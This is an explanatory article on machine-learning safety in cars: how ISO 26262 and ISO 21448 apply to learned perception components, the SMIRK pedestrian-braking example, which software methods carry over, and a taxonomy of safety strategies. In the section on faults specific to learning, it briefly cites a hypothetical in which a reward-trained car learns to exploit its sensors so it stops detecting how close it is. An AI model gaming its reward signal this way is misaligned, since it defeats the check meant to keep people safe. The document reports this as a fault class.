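# Machine-learning safety techniques and automotive safety standards: what they cover and what they leave unmet

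## The two standards, learned software and four safety strategies

Machine-learning safety in road vehicles concerns driving software that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following a programmer's rules. Carmakers use such software mostly for perception, where neural networks detect vehicles, lane markings and people in camera images. Two international standards describe how to develop safe electronics for cars. ISO 26262 covers systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers those that work as built but are still inadequate for the situation on the road. ISO 26262 dates from 2011, and many of its methods are designed for code that people write, read and check line by line, so it suits learned software poorly.

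### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

Emergency braking for pedestrians is a useful example because a Swedish consortium has published one such system in detail, including its training images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a braking assistant that combines a radar with a camera. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real vehicle.

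The radar tracks objects ahead, and a small program computes the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a pedestrian in midair. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full force. The pedestrian network is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data, while the time-to-collision program is ordinary code.

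A driving function's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it has to work, including roads, weather and speeds. SMIRK's covers only single-lane country roads on a clear day, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues held a workshop on how SMIRK could hurt someone and identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it.

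### ISO 26262: hazards from a malfunction

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of ISO 26262, addresses hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. These malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, or systematic ones, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the product. Part 3, on the concept phase, excludes what ISO calls the nominal performance of a system, so it doesn't cover how well a detector works when it has no faults.

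The process starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the hazardous events at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each one on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out these scales in full. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

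A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how much rigour the resulting requirements need. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the table is equivalent to adding them. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum is labelled QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL and requires no special safety measures under ISO 26262.

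If we assume high exposure (E4) for both of the pedestrian detector's hazards, for illustration, a missed pedestrian with severity S3 and an attentive driver (C1) adds up to 8, which gives ASIL B. Ghost braking with severity S2 or S3 and no chance of control (C3) adds up to 9 or 10, which gives ASIL C or D. Ghost braking gets the stricter grade because an attentive driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian. Without an attentive driver, the missed pedestrian would also rate C3 and move up to D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect a number of systems to move up in this way as automation increases.

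For each hazard, the engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle. SMIRK has one goal for both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that a safety goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and that the requirements engineers derive from the goal inherit the same ASIL.

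Part 6 of the standard governs software, and it follows the V-model. The left arm of the V goes down from the general to the particular, the right arm comes back up through testing, and each level on the left has a counterpart on the right:

| Design step | Matching test |
|---|---|
| Software safety requirements: what the software must do to meet the safety goal | Tests of the complete software against those requirements |
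| Architectural design: the components and how they interact | Integration tests of the components working together |
| Unit design and code: inputs, outputs, behaviour and error handling of each unit | Unit tests, including a measure of how much of the code they exercised |

For each step, Part 6 lists methods and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL. Graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions to preserve others, is recommended at A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only at D.

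The V depends on traceability, the ability to follow each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. SMIRK's time-to-collision program is easy to trace this way because an engineer specifies the formula, codes it and tests the code against it. But Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that a model like SMIRK's pedestrian network learns its target from examples and has no formal specification, so the bottom of the V's left arm is largely missing.

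### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) starts from the observation that a system with no faults in the ISO 26262 sense can still behave dangerously. Engineers usually call the standard SOTIF, after the initials of its title. Its introduction mentions machine learning. According to ISO, the standard covers emergency intervention systems and driving automation levels 1 to 5, but not cyberattacks.

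The cause of such a hazard is a functional insufficiency, either in the specification or in performance. The specification may be incomplete, as with SMIRK's requirements, which cover only upright pedestrians. A real car with the same requirements would not have to recognise someone lying on the road. Or the specification may be adequate but the performance falls short, as when a camera cannot make out a person in poor light. The circumstance that exposes the insufficiency, here the person's posture or the light, is the triggering condition.

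ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of the scenario, and whether the system's behaviour in it is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses a country road in clear daylight | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in thick fog, which the developers know the camera cannot handle |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untried situation that the detector would handle | Area 3: an untried mix of clothing, background and light in which the detector would miss the person |

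The work consists of shrinking Areas 2 and 3. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes how a scenario moves between areas. It uses the terms "safe" and "unsafe" from the 2019 edition. When analysis, road tests or simulation reveal a dangerous scenario that nobody had thought of, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The manufacturer then improves the system or restricts its use. Once tests show that the measure works, the scenario moves to Area 1. The industry experts interviewed for the report agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty, and what remains in it contributes to the product's residual risk.

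Becker and colleagues describe a simpler filter for this process, which has no ASILs. An event needs attention if it can injure someone (severity above S0) and is not easy to control (controllability above C0). The developers must then set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, for instance that the function is no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and collect evidence that they have met it.

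### A memory fault and a foggy road

If a bit flips in the memory that holds the pedestrian network's parameters and the network stops recognising people, that is a hardware fault, which ISO 26262 covers. Part 6 of the standard recommends a well-established remedy, error-correcting codes for data, at every ASIL. These codes can repair a flipped bit before it does any damage.

Now suppose the memory is intact but the car enters fog. The pedestrian appears in the image as a faint grey smudge, and the network does not detect them. No part has failed, so replacing the camera with an identical new one would not help. ISO 21448 covers this case, which calls for different remedies. Engineers can add a sensor that works better in fog, retrain the network, lower the permitted speed, or exclude fog from the operational design domain and make sure the system switches off when fog comes.

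The boundary between the two standards is less clear than these two cases suggest. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be regarded as a kind of systematic fault. It keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures, as ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. The distinction is harder to draw for learned components. Salay and colleagues count defects in a training set among the faults that an ISO 26262 analysis should look for, while the overview table in ISO 21448 lists the insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448. A detector that misses people in fog because its training images contained no fog could plausibly fall under either standard.

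So a developer has to run both analyses, because a low risk rating in one does not rule out a hazard in the other. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give the example of hands-off driving, a feature that steers on suitable motorways while the driver watches the road. Their hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rated unintended activation as QM, since the driver remains responsible. Their analysis under ISO 21448 found that the perception software could misclassify a road as suitable and so prompt the driver to let go of the wheel, a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. Under ISO 26262 alone, that software would have had no safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on both standards.

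### How a network learns, and three error rates

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. SMIRK's pedestrian-detection network has about 7.5 million of them. To set them, the team first generated images in the simulator. Eight human figures (six adults in different clothes, a child and a road worker) each walked 616 different courses, while the simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the person. In training, the network predicts where the pedestrian is, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the recorded answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The team ran through SMIRK's training images ten times.

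Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write out what this procedure minimises. With *m* training examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, a model *h* and a loss function *L*, it is the average loss, or empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The engineer, however, wants a low expected loss over every image the car could encounter. Nobody can calculate this because the distribution of those images is unknown. The loss also measures the distance between a prediction and its label rather than harm, so a ten-metre error in front of a child may add no more to the loss than a harmless one at the roadside.

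Three error rates follow from this, and confusing them is a common way to overrate a system.

**Training error** is the rate of mistakes a network makes on the images used to train it. A network can lower this rate by picking up incidental details of those images that don't apply to others.

**Test error** is the error rate on images held out of training. In Borg and colleagues' study, the network trained on three of the figures, the developers tested it on two others, and engineers from another company then ran an independent test on the last three, including the child. Within 80 metres, the network missed the pedestrian in 173 of 105,588 images in the first test and 210 of 158,066 in the second, or less than 0.2% in each.

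**Operational error** is the error rate in actual use, and it can be much higher. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that even a sample from the right distribution may contain almost nothing from its rare regions, where the model's behaviour depends on assumptions built into its design. They also point out that any one vehicle meets only a finite number of situations, so its own error rate can be higher than the average. Salay and colleagues note that the situations that matter most for safety are often the rare ones.

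The SMIRK data give one example of how quickly error rates can change. Beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover, the network and its image check together missed the child in 4,035 of 16,838 images, about one in four. SMIRK's operational error on real roads is unknown because every image came from a simulator.

An error in one image does not necessarily cause a collision either. At ten images per second, a single miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, but a run of misses as the car approaches a pedestrian can be fatal. SMIRK's requirements therefore also limit misses within any five consecutive images. Collisions can also happen without a perception error. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. Better perception would not have prevented these collisions, because the pedestrian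 had started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

### Four engineering strategies

The standards prescribe processes. To classify ways of making a design safer, Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four categories from general safety engineering, all of which predate machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard from the design instead of controlling it. For example, an airship that uses a nonflammable gas instead of hydrogen doesn't need equipment to keep the gas from igniting.

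A *safety margin*, which Varshney calls a safety reserve, is extra capacity kept to allow for uncertainty. A beam that can bear 30 tonnes but is expected to carry 10 has a safety factor of 3 and a margin of 20 tonnes. The builder does not need to know exactly what might go wrong, only that any extra load will stay within the reserve.

Under *safe fail*, the system stays safe when a part fails. For example, a train with a dead man's switch brakes if the driver collapses and lets go.

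*Procedural safeguards*, such as training, audits and posted warnings, depend on what people do. A warning sign on a high-voltage cabinet does not lower the voltage, and it works only if someone reads it.

Varshney and Alemzadeh tie the four strategies to a definition of safety based on risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected cost of harmful outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when those probabilities are unknown for lack of knowledge. Test error gives some information about risk. If fog never appeared in the data, its effects are a source of epistemic uncertainty, which a larger test set without fog would not reduce. Mohseni and colleagues later sorted machine-learning techniques under the same four strategies.

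For hand-written code, sufficient evidence under ISO 26262 is a chain from each hazard to a requirement, a piece of design and a passed test. A learned component breaks this chain in the middle. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, observe that the component's assumptions are in its architecture and training data, and the assumptions about where it may operate are in the test data, so reading the code reveals little about either. Researchers disagree about what should count as evidence that a learned component is safe enough. Some would repair the chain by adapting the methods of ISO 26262. Others would use techniques under the four strategies, a separate safety argument for every product, or a statistical target for the whole driving function.

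## Adapting the software methods of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lists its software methods by name, but each has a purpose. Engineers hold a code walk-through, for example, to find mistakes that tests might miss. Those who want to adapt ISO 26262 would keep the standard, identify what each method is for, and look for a way to achieve that purpose with a learned component.

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues give the fullest defence of this approach in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019). The car industry has worked with ISO 26262 since 2011, and carmakers expect their suppliers to follow it. A learned component also has to exchange data with ordinary safety software and run on safety-related hardware, so engineers would have to integrate and test it under ISO 26262 anyway. A separate standard would take a long time to agree on and might contradict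 the existing ones. ISO 26262 also leaves many details open. For example, it calls for fault injection tests, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how the system reacts, but doesn't define them in detail, so a version for neural networks could fit under the same heading.

### Where learning affects the standard

This view builds on a 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo. They reviewed all ten parts of the 2011 edition for areas where a learned component should be treated differently from other software, and found five, all in Part 3 (the concept phase) and Part 6 (software).

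ISO 26262 considers only harm from malfunctions when identifying hazards. Even if an assistance system works as built, a driver who overestimates it may stop watching the road, and one who relies on it for years may lose the skill to take over. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition of hazard that would include such effects. ISO 21448 now partly covers them because it deals with foreseeable misuse.

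Learned components also have their own kinds of faults, which can be in the structure of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from rewards and loses reward for driving too close to others. It could learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. But even with these faults, a learned component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues concluded that the existing failure analysis still applies, and that engineers mainly need better tools for finding the faults.

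The missing specification is a harder problem, because it leaves a gap in the V-model that no finite training set can fill. Some functions may be impossible to specify, because people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, not just from rules. Salay and colleagues would relax the demand for a complete specification of these functions. They doubted that more data could make up for an incomplete specification at high ASILs, so they also wanted fault tolerance. For instance, a disagreement between two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets would indicate a possible error.

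The other two areas are the software techniques that Part 6 lists and the share of a system that developers may leave to machine learning.

### What the 40% figure covers

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6. Of these, 34 apply to single units and the other 41 to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that people would still program the architecture, and sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups:

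| Group | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | Analysis of boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Applicable after adaptation | Walk-through | Reviewers cannot read a network's weights the way they read code |
| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained network has nothing that corresponds to a variable name |

Most techniques in the first group treat the software as a black box. Fault injection is an exception, because engineers can break links in a neural network or change its weights at random.

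Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the unit-level techniques, 13 or 14 out of 34, do not apply to learned components. That is less than a fifth of all 75 techniques, because the analysis left the 41 architectural techniques as they were. Later papers quote the figure less precisely. Mohseni and colleagues wrote in 2020 that about 40% of "software safety methods" do not apply, and mentioned unit design only in a parenthesis. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the figure without limiting it to unit design. A reader of that survey would conclude that some 30 of the 75 techniques do not apply, more than twice the number that Salay and colleagues found. Radlak and colleagues cite the same analysis as showing that 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques apply directly or after adaptation. This is hard to reconcile with the original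 statement that about 40% do not apply, regardless of the degree of recommendation.

More worryingly, Salay and colleagues found that most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply directly belong to the lower ASILs. A good share of the highly recommended techniques apply directly overall, but this share is an average over the four ASILs and hides wide variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard highly recommends five techniques at ASIL A, of which four carry over, and twenty at ASIL D, of which six do. The shares are 80% and 30%, so the average of 55% is well above the share at ASIL D. For the pedestrian detector, ghost braking was rated ASIL C or D, so its developers would get the least help from the existing methods where they needed the most rigour.

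Radlak and colleagues fairly object that this exercise does not measure how well the techniques that still apply catch the new kinds of failure. For example, changing a network's weights at random may show how a memory fault affects it, but not whether it will fail to detect a person in fog.

### Requiring the purpose instead of the method

Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard specify techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so the standard could specify "accepted clarity increasing techniques" and leave the choice to the developer. This would also help programmers who use functional languages, because many of the current rules are written for languages such as C or Java.

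This adaptation makes compliance a matter of judgement. An assessor can easily check whether a programmer has reused a variable name, but not whether a method of explaining a network makes it as clear as readable code. The maturity condition is also hard to meet. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) acknowledge in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that there was not yet consensus on most good practices in machine-learning development.

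Their report takes Part 6 requirement by requirement, this time counting 83 methods. It begins by estimating how much of the standard depends on two things that neural networks usually lack, a specification and an implementation that people can interpret. For each ASIL *a*, they calculated the share of methods that remain usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method *m* still works and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, so losing a highly recommended method counts double. They did this separately for verification, which checks a design against its specification through reviews and analysis, and for testing. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores are:

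| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testing methods hardly depend on interpretability, but three quarters of verification methods cannot be used without it. A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images typically has neither a full specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but it cannot be higher than the lower figure in each column, because a method would have to be usable under both conditions. The score is therefore at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

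Under the first proposed requirement, developers must assess whether ordinary programming could meet a safety requirement before using machine learning, and must program it if so. Ordinary programming cannot meet the requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" because nobody can list what makes something a pedestrian. It can meet "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" by using radar or laser sensors with conventional signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a programmed detector might be enough for collision avoidance, though not if the car had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

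For software that passes through the gate as a learned component, the main adaptations are as follows:

| Purpose | Method for written code | Counterpart for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| State what the unit must do | Complete specification | The strongest partial specification available, plus requirements for the data |
| Choose cases that represent the inputs | Test cases from requirements and boundary values | The same methods, used for training data as well, with more examples where the risk is higher |
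| Keep the design understandable | Naming conventions, low complexity | The most interpretable type of model that can do the task |
| Find mistakes by reading | Walk-through, inspection | The same, but only if people can interpret the model |
| Rule out success by accident | None listed | An analysis of why each test passed or failed |

Salay and Czarnecki would also require every feature the model uses to be causally connected to its output. For example, the average brightness of an image may correlate with the presence of pedestrians in a particular data set, but it is no reason to believe that a pedestrian is there.

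### What a partial specification can catch

A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output. Unlike a training set, which covers only its own examples, it covers an unlimited number of cases. Developers can use it to select data, steer training, check the finished network, and reject impossible outputs while the car is driving.

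For a detector with a yes-or-no output, Salay and Czarnecki distinguish between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. If the network detects a 10-foot pedestrian, it is almost certainly wrong. SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in midair works the same way. A sufficient condition holds only for pedestrians, such as being a standing figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head in the right places. If something in the image meets this condition and the network detects no pedestrian, it has missed one.

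Sufficient conditions are much harder to use. To check this one, the software would have to recognise legs and heads, which are no easier to specify than pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest models that describe the body as a set of connected parts, which people can understand and software can match against an image, though these models also learn partly from examples. So the constraints that are easy to check mostly catch false alarms, and they protect more against ghost braking than against missing a pedestrian.

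Invariants help with both. An invariant is a change *g* to the input image *I* that should leave the answer of the detector *F* as it was:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For example, a network that detects a person in a picture should still detect them after snow is added. If it doesn't, the developers have found a miss without having to define a pedestrian. This works only for changes that someone has thought of and can simulate convincingly. It also doesn't catch a network that misses the person in both pictures, because that network satisfies the invariant.

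Part 6 has an unexpectedly strict requirement that unit tests demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, at any ASIL. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can correct every known error. For hardware, engineers accept a very low rate of random failures because they cannot eliminate them. SMIRK's miss rate of less than 0.2% in its first test is good for a neural network, but on Salay and Czarnecki's reading it leaves 173 failures to assess.

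### The Swedish workshops

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops in the Swedish car industry, with companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. None of the participants could say whether a network's misclassifications can be treated as hardware failures and, if so, whether the target failure rates for hardware apply to them. They also did not know whether a network is a software unit or a larger component, how to express its required accuracy, or what complete test coverage would mean for it.

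Borg and colleagues followed this up in 2017 with a survey of 49 practitioners, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Of the 49, 29 agreed that their organisations found features based on machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising remedy, ahead of the formal and probabilistic methods favoured in academic papers. The sample was small, recruited largely through the researchers' own network and LinkedIn, and included no one who claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is therefore evidence of how unprepared the industry felt at the time, but not of whether adapting the standard would work.

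Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap between machine learning and ISO 26262 probably called for new standards rather than incremental updates. ISO has since taken a middle course with ISO/PAS 8800, a new document that tailors ISO 26262 and includes an annex analyzing the gaps.

### Driving networks without units

The adaptations above work only if learning is confined to small units with defined jobs. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network has no separate lane detector or path planner for an assessor to examine. Researchers may find parts that seem to do a particular job, but nobody designed them, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. In some cases, an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a system with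 a programmed architecture. Salay and Czarnecki therefore restricted their adaptation to single components. Radlak and colleagues wanted to consider learning from the concept phase onwards, but also left out end-to-end networks.

Some carmakers have done the opposite. In version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Tesla replaced hand-written driving code with one end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips (Chen, *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*). Version 14 followed in October 2025. In November 2026 the company began to release version 15, which it says upgrades every part of the network (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Learning is also spreading to tasks that used to be separate, such as navigation. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe an end-to-end navigation model that learns from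 the routes Tesla's customers prefer and is used, for now, only at the start and end of a trip.

Other manufacturers are buying the technology from Wayve, a London company. Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement in September 2026 to put Wayve's AI Driver into cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). It was Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). Nissan plans to use the same software across a wide range of models, starting in Japan in 2027 (Dnews, a Greek news site, *Η Nissan και η Wayve ενώνουν δυνάμεις*).

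These systems are not necessarily one undivided network. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) found in January 2026 that conventional modular software still dominated deployment. It places Tesla and Wayve in an intermediate class, modular end-to-end designs, in which developers train perception, prediction and planning together but keep some division between them. Some of these designs produce intermediate results that people can inspect, such as a map of the space that other vehicles occupy.

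Engineers can test an intermediate map by comparing it with the real scene and checking it against partial specifications. But it is a weaker boundary than the interface between two programmed units. Ullrich and colleagues explain that with fixed interfaces, engineers can secure each module separately and update it without securing the whole system again. This becomes difficult when prediction and planning influence each other, because the loop as a whole can misbehave even if every value passed between them is permissible. Moreover, in many newer designs the modules exchange learned numerical codes that have no agreed meaning for a human reader.

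Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, keeps more of the old structure. At an industry summit in September 2026, it presented a design in which a classical system and a learned reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026* (2026) reports that the in-car version of the learned model has about two billion parameters, some 250 times as many as SMIRK's pedestrian network. The classical system and the arbitration layer still have boundaries, so engineers can specify and test them in roughly the usual way. How much safety this adds depends on whether the arbitration layer can recognise a bad path from the learned model and whether the classical system has proposed a better one.

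When a single network maps sensor data to a path, the unit-level methods are much less applicable than the 40% figure suggests. Developers can check the requirement that SMIRK detect pedestrians within 80 metres by comparing its output with the ground truth. If a network outputs only a path, they cannot tell from the path alone whether it slowed down for a pedestrian or for some other reason. They also cannot apply rules about the height of pedestrians, although they can still write constraints for the path itself. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), for example, applies formal verification to a network's steering output in poor visibility. Black-box tests still apply, but they test the entire driving function. Salay and colleagues could leave the 41 architectural techniques alone because people would program the architecture, but those techniques no longer apply to the extent that the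 network replaces that architecture.

The ASILs add to the difficulty because a single network that serves every safety goal would have to meet the strictest ASIL assigned to any of them, and the fewest methods carry over at that level. In a modular system, engineers can confine the strictest requirements to the components that need them. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a detector that both locates and classifies objects. If only the location matters for safety, only the locating function has to meet those requirements.

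Developers of end-to-end driving systems have so far relied on other evidence. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence of these systems' safety consists mostly of benchmark results. It predicts that practical systems will need run-time mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner.

The human driver is the other safeguard. Tesla still requires drivers to watch the road with version 15, and Mercedes-Benz and Wayve describe their planned product as driving assistance. In October 2026, however, Tesla's head of AI software said the first customer cars could join the company's robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. In the earlier example, removing the driver raises the rating for a missed pedestrian from ASIL B to ASIL D, and the network may have no pedestrian detector that engineers could test separately.

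## Sorting machine-learning techniques by safety strategy

To adapt ISO 26262, engineers check which of its methods still work for machine learning. They can also start with existing machine-learning techniques and ask what kind of safety each one could add. This section sorts those techniques by four strategies: inherently safe design, safety margin, safe fail and procedural safeguard. The strategies come from *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008), which groups 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature under them.

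### The first mapping

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) introduced the idea of sorting machine-learning techniques into the four groups. Varshney used the same definition of safety, in terms of risk and epistemic uncertainty, and counted an event as harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold. A wrong diagnosis is therefore a safety matter, but a badly compressed video is not. Ordinary training reduces risk but does not address uncertainty, so Varshney looked for additional techniques.

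For inherently safe design, Varshney proposed using interpretable models and excluding inputs that have no causal link to the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM, where a model predicted which employees would resign within six months. Because the model consisted of readable rules, people could see that some of its predictions depended on contracts that obliged staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. This pattern fitted the past data but would not hold in future, and it might have gone unnoticed in a model that people could not interpret.

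The same project illustrates safe fail. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar, so the team referred such cases to a person. Programmers usually make a model abstain when a case lies close to the boundary between two classes. Varshney warned that this trigger is unreliable where there are no training examples, because the position of the boundary there is a guess. An unusual case can lie far from the boundary, so the model will not abstain even though it was trained on nothing similar.

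The safety margin has a mathematical form. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions in which a model *h* will work, R(h, θ) for its risk in those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best possible model if the conditions were known. Developers then choose the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

minimise over h: max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

As an invented example, suppose the best possible detectors would miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog. Detector A misses 1% in clear weather and 20% in fog, while detector B misses 3% and 8%. If one image in twenty shows fog, A misses fewer pedestrians on average, 1.95% against 3.25%. But A's worst shortfall from the best possible rate is 15 percentage points and B's is only 3, so a developer who does not know how much fog the car will meet should prefer B. Using the ratio of the two rates instead of their difference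 gives the equivalent of a safety factor.

Varshney's procedural safeguards are mainly for the people who build and run a model. A well-designed interface can warn them against mistakes in preparing data or setting up tests, and open code and data let outsiders audit the result.

Varshney's examples were decisions about people, such as loans and prison sentences. Varshney and Alemzadeh extended the scheme to self-driving cars and found that it fitted less well. They knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design based on, for example, interpretable models. They also pointed out that when a decision is due within milliseconds, there is no time to refer it to a person, so the system can only stop itself in some reasonable way. Both papers describe their lists of techniques as incomplete and far from fully developed.

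### Five requirements that learned components do not meet

Mohseni and colleagues, at Nvidia and Texas A&M University, applied the scheme to automotive standards. They first identified five gaps between what ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require and what a learned component can provide.

The first gap is in design specification, which ISO 26262 requires but a network trained on examples lacks. The network may therefore learn something its designers did not intend, and reviewers have no document to check it against. Mohseni and colleagues suggest splitting a large network into smaller ones with narrower tasks, which are easier to specify.

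Implementation transparency concerns the traceability that ISO 26262 requires between requirements and design. Explanation methods offer some insight into a network. For example, one showed that a steering network had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. But nobody has proved that such explanations are complete enough for traceability. Developers use them to improve their networks, but rarely to support a safety assessment.

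For testing and verification, ISO 26262 requires evidence that the unit tests exercised the code. Depending on the ASIL, the tests must run every statement, every branch, or every condition that can change a decision. This coverage is informative for ordinary code, where an untested branch may hide a mistake. But most networks put every image through the same sequence of calculations, so a single image can run nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. A formal proof would be far more informative, but verifying a deep network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

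The gap in performance and robustness comes from ISO 21448, which treats the learned component as a black box and requires its residual risk to be acceptable. A low test error is not enough to show that the risk is acceptable, because the error in operation may be higher.

Finally, both standards suggest run-time monitoring, in which a separate function detects errors while the car is driving. Monitors for ordinary software use rules to detect a crashed program, a brief hardware error or a car that has left its operational design domain. A network that overlooks a pedestrian doesn't break these rules. Its output looks normal, and the network may assign it high confidence.

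### The mapping

Mohseni and colleagues then assigned eight groups of techniques to three of the four strategies. The table below adds the gap each group addresses and what remains open. Some of the open points come from *Practical Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a much larger survey whose revised version is titled *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*.

| Strategy | Technique | Gap addressed | Gap left open |
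|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Formal specification of the network's task | Design specification | Nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising people in images |
| Inherently safe design | Explanations of the network and its outputs | Implementation transparency | Explanations may be incomplete |
| Inherently safe design | Formal verification | Testing and verification | Exact proofs work mainly for small networks and simple inputs |
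| Safety margin | Training for new surroundings | Performance and robustness | A gain under one kind of shift can be a loss under another |
| Safety margin | Training against noise, snow, fog and similar corruptions | Performance and robustness | Resistance to artificial corruptions may not carry over to natural ones |
| Safe fail | Estimates of the network's uncertainty | Run-time monitoring | Many methods are too slow for use while driving |
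| Safe fail | Detection of errors on familiar inputs | Run-time monitoring | The network gives fewer answers, and the car must manage without them |
| Safe fail | Detection of out-of-distribution inputs | Run-time monitoring | Unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones are hard to detect |
| Procedural safeguard | Displays that show the driver how certain the system is | None of the five; helps to prevent misuse | Mohseni and colleagues left this strategy to future work |

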